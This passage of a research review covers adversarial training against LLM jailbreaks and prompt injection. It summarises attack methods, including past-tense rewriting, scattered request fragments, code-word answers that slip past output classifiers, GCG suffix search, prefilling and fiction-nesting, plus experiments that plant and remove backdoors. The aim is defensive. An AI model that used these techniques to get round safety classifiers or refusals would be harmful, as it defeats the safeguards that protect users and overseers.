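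Rainbow Teaming is partly a form of adversarial training, since it searches for prompts that beat a particular model. But the developer runs the search once before training, while adversarial training repeats it as the model changes. The choice of target also matters, because prompts found against one model worked about half as often on other models. Those found against Mistral 7B, a weaker target, succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat, so a developer who collects red-team data on a model that is easy to attack may learn little about the failures of a more resistant one.

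In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method, which starts with a written "constitution" that lists harmful kinds of content, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals, and harmless kinds, such as explanations of school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests for each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then varies these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions, adding known jailbreak techniques and combining several of these changes. The team uses the data to train two classifiers and leaves the language model that users talk to unchanged. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security and give the amount of training data only in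 relative terms.

### Results on attacks absent from training

All three methods greatly reduced the success of attacks that were not in the training data, although these attacks differed in how new they were.

| Training data | Test attacks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, 1,200 prompts | New prompts from the same search | 92% | 0.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming, 1,200 prompts | PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
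| Rainbow Teaming, 1,200 prompts | The same search, run again on the trained model | 92% | 39% |
| WildJailbreak, 200,000 examples | New prompts made in the same way | 71.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak, 200,000 examples | DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Jailbreaks using techniques left out of training | 86% | under 5% |

The drop to 0.3% is the least surprising result, because the test prompts came from the same grid and the same rewriting model as the training prompts. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers, was new to the trained model, but it was already weak against Llama 2-chat before the training. Running the search again is the hardest of the three tests, because the attacker can adapt to the trained model. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training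 to lower the 39%. Training on the 1,200 prompts fixed nearly all the failures that the first search found, but a second search still found many more.

The WildJailbreak test used a Llama 2 7B model trained on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from the new dataset. A comparison model trained on older public safety data answered 27.3% of the DAN prompts, nearly twice as many as the WildJailbreak model, even though the older data included jailbreaks from the DAN collection. This result favors breadth, but the researchers suspect that the older data also had lower-quality responses. DAN prompts circulated widely online, so the logs that WildTeaming mined may include some of them.

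Sharma and colleagues' test set was more clearly separate from the training data. It contained 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using techniques and transformations absent from that data. Some were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. Refusals of ordinary user traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

The classifier that checks answers did better on these new attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because the new techniques altered the prompts, while the answers may still have resembled those in training, and because many of the attacks garbled the model's answers in ways that looked more suspicious. Much of the protection may therefore come from harmful answers resembling one another however the attacker phrases the question. Chemical weapons are also a narrow subject, and covering every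 kind of harmful request would be much harder.

About 183 active participants also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this was not a test of a usable system.

Further testing found two ways around the first generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble them. Other attacks get the model to answer in code words or metaphors, which look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions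 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues warn, based on this difference, that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy was mainly to change the classifier's input. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the question, and the standard classifier for prompts worked well for this without special training. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The final version adds a first check that takes little compute and uses the language model's activations. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. No attack got detailed answers to all eight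 questions.

These rates are based on few events. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The three newer designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts combined, which is better evidence of a real improvement, though the protected models and the reward scheme also changed. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for one of the three designs, using automated tools and substantial effort.

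### Variety or amount

Sharma and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data. They increased the number of transformations while keeping the training data at a quarter of the full set, and the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks, so variety helps even without extra data. In a separate experiment, adding data also improved the classifiers substantially, so the amount seems to matter too.

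The WildJailbreak experiments cannot neatly separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more varied ones, because each added jailbreak usually brings a new combination of tactics. Adding just 2,000 examples to 150,000 general ones made the model much safer. Raising the average rate of appropriate responses (refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones) above 95% took up to 60,000 examples.

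The mix of examples also made a large difference. A model trained only on WildJailbreak's plain requests, harmful and harmless, answered 57.5% of the dataset's test jailbreaks. A model trained only on its jailbreak-style prompts answered 2.5% of the test jailbreaks. However, it answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests from another benchmark, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on everything.

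Harmless examples seem to improve protection as well as reduce over-refusal. Without them, the model answered 36.7% of the DAN prompts, up from 14.0% with the full mixture, although leaving them out probably also made the training set smaller. It also refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues found that including the harmless half of the constitution raised their classifiers' robustness by over 40%. They set the classifiers' thresholds to limit false alarms, so a classifier that recognizes harmless requests better can be stricter with the rest.

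But more variety is not always better. Mintun and colleagues could add unrelated image alterations with little harm, whereas Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples may make a classifier worse. An altered picture of a bus usually still shows a bus, but a rewritten request can lose its harmful meaning and keep its "harmful" label. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks out of their later classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the harmful categories.

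### The past-tense gap

The best-known counterexample is much simpler than most jailbreaks. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. It allowed up to 20 rewritings per request and counted a success if any of them worked. On GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the success rate rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88%, and a single rewriting worked 57% of the time. The success rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B.

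Those figures depend on GPT-4's judgment of which answers were harmful. A stricter judge put the rate for GPT-4o at 65%. According to the same judge, GCG suffixes optimized on another model worked on GPT-4o 1% of the time, so the model resisted a known, elaborate attack much better than a new, simple one. Using the future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judged by GPT-4. These models are now old, but in 2026 Hu and colleagues, who train on varied prompts generated by a diffusion language model, still listed past-tense rewriting among the simple changes that defeat adversarially trained models.

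Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They made 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired them with refusals and mixed them with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the trained models on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless ones.

| Share of past-tense refusals in training | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
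|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, but in this experiment stopping it completely meant refusing at least 22% of the harmless requests. The 2% mixture was a better compromise, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. The test applied the same kind of rewriting to new requests, which is the mildest of the three senses of "unseen".

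Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the success of past-tense requests to their lying outside the distribution of the refusal examples. Earlier studies had found that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, and the two researchers suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses. This would fit the image results, where Mintun and colleagues measured resemblance inside a network. A model may represent two prompts very differently even if they seem almost identical to a person. The claim about languages is less certain, since Hu and colleagues list translation as another simple change that still works as a jailbreak.

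### Does coverage work, or does it always miss something?

A hopeful reading of this result is that the data simply lacked past-tense examples. A developer who notices such a gap can close it with a few hundred examples, and each repair leaves fewer gaps. But the result can also be read as discouraging, because models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had this gap to some degree. If so many safety teams can overlook something as ordinary as the past tense, they have probably overlooked other things.

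The readings differ mainly on how many gaps remain and whether developers will find them before attackers do. Even if every new jailbreak recombines old tricks, nobody can train on all combinations. The 5,688 tactics in the WildTeaming logs form about 16 million pairs. If each of WildJailbreak's 82,728 jailbreaks used seven tactics and no pair repeated, the dataset would contain only about 11% of those pairs. The case for coverage therefore depends on models learning to recognize unfamiliar combinations of familiar tricks.

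The results on held-out attacks are good evidence that models can do this to a considerable extent. But the attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers show that attackers can also defeat a defense by recombining known tricks. Participants in the prototype test had already tried splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts and encoding text, and the later attacks combined versions of both ideas. More examples of each trick might have helped, but a classifier that sees only the answer cannot decode a metaphor defined in the question.

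Fine-tuning the language model on red-team attacks may also generalize less well than training a separate classifier. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse successful attacks, but the refusals did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers.

### Letting an attacker model look for the gaps

Self-play is meant to find missing attacks automatically. An attacker model learns to write jailbreaks, a defender model learns to refuse them, and each improves in response to the other. But the attacker may settle on a few tricks that work, and a high success rate would not show that its attacks are varied. In the WildTeaming tests, PAIR was about as good as WildTeaming at finding one successful attack on each request, but it used roughly half as many distinct tactics against most models.

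OpenAI's *GPT-Red* lists diversity among its goals, so that its attacker does not end up using a single style. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), in which one model is both attacker and defender, acknowledges that the starting requests and the model's own inventiveness limit the variety of its attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured diversity in three training runs and found no reduction by its criterion, a score of 0.75 or less. The runs scored 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79, but the uncertainty range for the lowest score was 0.71 to 0.87, so a reduction in that run is still possible.

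Some self-play defenses do help against outside attacks. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) trains defenders against "mosaic" attacks, which work through a sequence of fragments. On held-out mosaic attacks, its Qwen-based defender lowered attack success from 17.0% to 7.7%, and its Gemma-based defender lowered it from 63.0% to 48.5%, a proportionally smaller drop. The Qwen-based defender also cut attack success on prompts from two outside collections, by 68.3% on AdvBench and 52.6% on WildJailbreak.

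*CHASE* (2026) is a closer test of new attack families. Its defender trained only on the output of one learned attacker, which had no exposure to the five methods used in the test. Four of these methods were much less successful against the trained defender, including an attack based on persuasion techniques, one that evolves its prompts by repeated mutation, and PAIR. The success rate of the fifth method, translation, rose from 4% to 11.5%. According to *CHASE*, this is probably because the new training slightly weakened the refusals the model had already learned in other languages. The defender also answered all of 100 ordinary harmless requests, although these were not borderline cases like those Andriushchenko and Flammarion used.

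## The case for training on attacks found by search

A developer who expects any collection of jailbreaks to have gaps can instead train against the strongest attack available. If the worst-case loss is low, the loss is low on every input in the perturbation set, including attacks nobody has tried. On this view, the developer needs a very good search rather than a long list of jailbreaks.

The argument holds only if the search finds something close to the worst input and a new jailbreak lies inside the set that the search covers. For images, Mądry and colleagues could test the first condition by restarting the search from many random points. Both conditions are harder to meet for text.

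### Why the search is hard for text

A suffix attack usually aims at the start of the answer, because a model that begins by agreeing to help will often continue. For a harmful request $x$ and a target opening $t$, GCG looks for a suffix $s$ that minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(t\mid x\oplus s),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the opening and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ forms, far too many to try.

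The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the vector that represents a token, but replacing one token with another is a large jump, and the gradient can be badly wrong about where it leads. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements, which it then has to try. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a version with these steps:

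1. Start with an arbitrary suffix of 10 tokens.
2. Compute the gradient and use it to list the 256 most promising replacements for each token.
3. Choose 128 single replacements from these lists and run the model on each of the resulting prompts.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss and go back to the second step.

Each round of the search runs the model on 128 prompts to change a single token. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that producing one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a processor then common in AI research. Adversarial training needs thousands of attacks, and they go out of date as the model changes. A 2023 experiment saved this time by training on a fixed set of attacks, but according to Mazeika and colleagues the results were negative.

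### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves time by not starting each search from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each with a target opening. Before every update of the model, the program picks eight prompts at random and improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model. The improved prompts stay in the pool, so later searches start from attacks fitted to a slightly earlier version of the model. Every 50 updates, the program resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

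The model then trains on a loss with three parts:

$$L=\underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $x$ is the whole attack prompt, including its suffix. The "away" part lowers the probability of the harmful opening. This part of the loss is about 2.3 when the model gives that opening a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The "toward" part raises the probability of a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$. The last part is the ordinary training loss on a collection of harmless conversations, which preserves the model's general ability.

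Training Mistral 7B this way took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The updates used 4,000 improved prompts. Producing each one from scratch would have taken 20 minutes, so the search alone would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for its 13B version, the next most robust models. The gain was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of attack. The loss may partly explain the smaller gain, because its first two parts concern particular strings and don't directly address attacks that get a harmful answer with some other opening.

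The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for the standard chat version of Mistral 7B. The loss is modest, but MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal.

### Does protection against a strong attack cover weaker ones?

Howe and colleagues tested this on many more models. They made classifiers out of ten Pythia models, which range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family. The classifiers had six tasks: recognizing spam, telling whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

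In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. They increased the search from 8 to 64 steps of GCG over the rounds, because an attack of constant strength soon stopped working. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues measured large losses on images.

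The team then tested the trained models on other attacks. BEAST builds an attack suffix one token at a time without using gradients. RandomToken tries random suffixes until one works.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG | BEAST | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG | GCG with the tokens placed 90% of the way through the prompt | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
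| GCG | GCG with the tokens placed at the start | Not reliably at any size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Slightly for small models (from above 95% success to below 75%), less for large ones |

These results partly support the argument for training on strong attacks. Training on GCG protected against BEAST, which is weaker, while training on random suffixes did little against GCG. But robustness to strong suffixes did not protect the models when the same search method placed its tokens at the start of the prompt, an attack they had not trained on. The evidence for this failure is thinner than the rest because the attack took a lot of compute, and Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed.

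### Who gains more from extra computing power

An attacker can respond to a better defense by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation the attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If $D$ is the computation spent on the defense and $A$ is what the attacker then needs, their results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1.$$

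If $s=0.5$, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute only doubles the compute the attacker needs. The exponent was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. It was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The defender trains a model once, while the attacker spends compute on each input, so the exponent alone does not determine which of them uses more in total. In one case, a spam attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used only ten times as much compute as that single attack cut the success rate to below 10%.

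Increasing model size also favored the defender. When the defender used a given fraction of pretraining compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Extrapolating from models of up to about 12 billion parameters, Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more compute.

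Larger size seems to improve robustness mainly when combined with training on attacks found by search. Howe and colleagues found that, without such training, larger classifiers were more robust on some tasks but not others. Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within families of chat models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found no relationship in seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

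By using classification tasks, Howe and colleagues could compare models of very different sizes and count successes without a judge. But a spam filter has only two possible answers, while a chatbot can give partial help, add a warning or answer a slightly different question. They included one task with harmful requests and written answers, but did not run adversarial training on it. All their attacks insert tokens into a prompt without changing the original text, so the study provides no evidence about rephrasing attacks.

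### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes give an attacker more freedom and take more compute for a defender to search for during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on shorter ones, whose length grows like $\sqrt{M}$, should be enough to withstand suffixes of length $M$.

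They prove a version of this for a much simpler system, a one-layer "linear transformer" that learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ points, each with a value that depends linearly on the point's $d$ coordinates, and the model has to predict the value for a new point. The attacker adds $M$ further examples and may move each added point by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. Training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ of these altered examples and testing uses $M_{\text{test}}$. The worst-case error $R$ then satisfies

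$$R\;\le\;O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the lengths. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, $M_{\text{test}}^2$ grows 16-fold, and doubling the training length makes $M_{\text{train}}^4$ grow by the same factor.

The proof needs several assumptions:

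- Neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt.
- The distance $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, to imitate the large choice of tokens in a real vocabulary.
- Training starts from small parameter values and continues indefinitely.
- Training minimizes an upper limit on the adversarial loss, because the exact inner search is too hard to analyze.

Real language models meet few of these conditions. The bound is also loose. Before the simplification above, it is always more than four times the error of a model that predicts zero for every prompt. The theorem therefore describes how a limit on the error changes with suffix length, but it cannot show that the trained model does well.

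The experiments matter more for practice. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut GCG's success rate by at least 30% at every length tested. Across combinations of training length $M_{\text{train}}$ and test length $M_{\text{test}}$, the success rate correlated positively with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, with a coefficient above 0.7 for all five models.

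This is good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but weaker evidence for the square root. Attack success would probably also correlate with other ratios that rise with the attacker's suffix length and fall with the defender's. The 48 data points for each model are also not independent, because they come from only six rounds of training with different suffix lengths.

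Shorter suffixes reduce training time moderately. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes, so making the suffixes ten times as long only doubled the time.

A longer suffix is a stronger attack of the same family. Fu and colleagues also tried four other suffix attacks. Two of them almost never worked after the training. For the other two, including BEAST, the link between suffix length and success was inconsistent. They also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception, the second of which places the request inside layers of fiction.

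| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5-token suffixes | 20-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suffix training clearly helped against both PAIR and DeepInception. But most of the gain against PAIR came with the shortest suffixes, and training on stronger attacks added little or nothing. Some of that initial gain may come from extra practice at refusing harmful requests, which training on plain requests could provide with less compute. The DeepInception results support the search better, at least on Vicuna, where training on longer suffixes reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

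### Training an attacker instead of searching each time

By 2026 the largest published efforts had moved from optimizing each attack separately to training a language model to write attacks, so much of the computation for the search happens during the attacker's training. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes combining automated red teaming with adversarial training as common practice in industry. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a trained attacker to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

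OpenAI's later system, *GPT-Red*, used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind the company's recent GPT-5 models. In each round, the attacker gets a goal, such as stealing private data, and a place to put its text, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The attacker is rewarded if that version follows the rules and achieves the goal. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything.

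One experiment in *GPT-Red* is evidence for the value of a strong search. It trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

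In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a small class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also found that training an attacker and defender together tends to reduce the variety of attacks, and warned that this may limit robustness to unfamiliar ones. The larger runs therefore need some of the variety emphasized in the case for red-team data.

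OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and held some of them back for testing. In one test, the model trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and was tested on the stronger half. Other tests used unfamiliar datasets, and one used coding tasks, which this training had left out entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test and 89% in the best one. On direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections.

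These are large gains, and the coding result suggests that the protection extends to new situations. But they are harder to credit to the search alone, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI had trained each one since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In a replica of a 2025 red-teaming competition, new attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, but GPT-Red wrote them, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the original competition, though those people had no chance to adapt to the new model.

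The evidence that this training protects against jailbreaks is weaker than the evidence for prompt injection. GPT-Red had some training in steering conversations toward harmful help, but less than in prompt injection, and the main results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares complete sets of safeguards, so we can't tell from its results how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance came from adversarial training.

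## The case for training against altered internal representations

Searching for attack prompts is slow, and it finds only the kinds of prompt it is set up to produce. Adversarial training on internal representations searches over the model's activations instead. Jailbreaks that look very different to a person may have similar effects inside the model. If so, a model that still refuses when its activations are altered this way should also refuse prompts that nobody has thought of.

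Some direct evidence comes from *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared a model's activations for harmful requests before and after the requests were rewritten by five jailbreak methods, including GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. All five methods moved the activations toward those of harmless requests. Adaptive Attack, which fits a prompt template to the model by random search, produced the greatest overlap and was also the most successful of the five against Llama-3 8B.

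*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) builds on a related finding by Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal in chat models mainly to a single direction in the activations, a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this pattern makes the models comply with harmful requests. If jailbreaks succeed by weakening the same pattern, a developer can train against that weakening without knowing which prompts cause it.

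### Moving the search inside the model

Casper and colleagues describe a model as two functions, $f$ for the layers up to a chosen point and $g$ for the rest. Adversarial training on inputs then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

and latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

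Only the position of $\delta_i$ differs. Each training step of LAT works as follows:

1. Run the input through the first layers and record the activations.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a change to the activations, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations and adjust the model's parameters to make the output correct again.

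Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent works on them even when the input is text. Casper and colleagues use altered activations to stand in for the effects of inputs that the developer did not foresee. They do not expect a real attacker to alter activations directly.

The formula shows when this should work. Suppose a new prompt $x'$ produces activations close to those of a training prompt $x$, so that $\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon$. Then

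$$L\big(g(f(x')),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big),$$

however different the two prompts look. A model with a low worst-case loss around $x$ therefore handles $x'$ as well. This is only a rough guide for real jailbreaks. Most of them contain more tokens than the plain request, and each token has its own set of activations, so there is no simple distance between the two prompts. The search may also miss the worst alteration.

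Continuous adversarial training (CAT) makes its changes earlier, in the vectors that represent the input tokens. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replace the vectors $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$ of a harmful request with $E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n$, where no $\delta_i$ may exceed a fixed size. Each step of the search is

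$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is a harmful answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. After ten steps, the model trains on the altered request with a loss like R2D2's, including the part that uses ordinary conversations. The ten steps take ten runs of the model forward and ten backward, whereas each GCG attack in R2D2 takes more than 2,500 forward runs.

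### Images, text classifiers and generated text

In three experiments, Casper and colleagues compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs and with training that made random changes to the activations, equal in size to LAT's. They first planted backdoors, which are faults that a particular trigger sets off, and then trained each model further on clean data with one of the three methods. They varied the size of the alterations and tested the models at several points during training. For each method, they plotted performance on clean data against performance on the attacks and drew a curve through the models that no other model beat on both. A larger area under the curve means better trade-offs between the two.

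The image experiment used a ResNet-50 and 18 of the attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, leaving out the two that resemble ordinary pixel attacks. Every point on the curve came from LAT, which improved the area under the curve by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. Most of the networks that pixel training produced were less robust to the 18 attacks than before. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training helps against their attacks, but Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because it also helped in some of their own runs. Casper and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, which may account for part of the difference.

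The backdoors in this experiment changed the label of any picture that contained the trigger. LAT's advantage was again 68% when the trigger was a small patch pasted onto the picture, but only 1.5% when it was a natural feature of the scene.

The second experiment was much less favorable to LAT. The model, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognize passages in which someone gets injured, and the test attacks were passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. LAT's improvement in the area under the curve was only 1.1% larger than adversarial training's, and 1.0% larger for removing backdoors. LAT did best among models that balanced clean and robust performance, but not along the whole curve. The comparison was also narrower than in the image experiment, because Casper and colleagues altered the token vectors for their "input" training to avoid a search over words. The test therefore compared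 two kinds of internal alteration, one before the first layer and one at the third of 24 layers.

In the third experiment, Casper and colleagues first trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts and implanted eight backdoors that made it produce nonsense after a keyword. They then trained it on desirable texts only and measured how well it forgot the undesirable texts and the backdoors. They ran the experiment with two datasets.

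| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Removing backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Input training better |

The backdoors were the same in both cases, so which method removed them better depended on the choice of ordinary training text. In some runs, all three methods made a backdoor stronger, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could not have noticed.

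None of the three experiments tested jailbreaks. They support LAT strongly for images but only weakly for text. In all three, the search only pushed the model away from the right answer, which could make a chatbot produce gibberish.

### Steering toward a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed what the search looks for. Their version, targeted LAT, starts with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $r$ and a refusal $c$. The search minimizes

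$$-\log p\big(r\mid f(x)+\delta\big)\;-\;\log\big(1-p(c\mid f(x)+\delta)\big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

which makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The training then keeps the alteration in place and minimizes the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged. The alterations affect only the positions of the request's tokens, at four hidden layers spread through the model. A further part of the loss keeps the model's behavior on harmless conversations close to the original.

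Sheshadri and colleagues applied this to Llama-3 8B and also altered the token vectors, much as CAT does. Their training prompts were plain harmful requests, chosen to cover different topics, and included no jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With altered representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
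| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (an older token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, but it did not help against PAIR, and training against altered representations lowered every attack success rate that was still above zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. These results do not show how much altering the hidden layers added, because they do not include a version trained only on altered token vectors.

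The rates also depend heavily on the judge. With a second automated judge, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0%, six times the figure in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues report that both judges ranked the defenses similarly.

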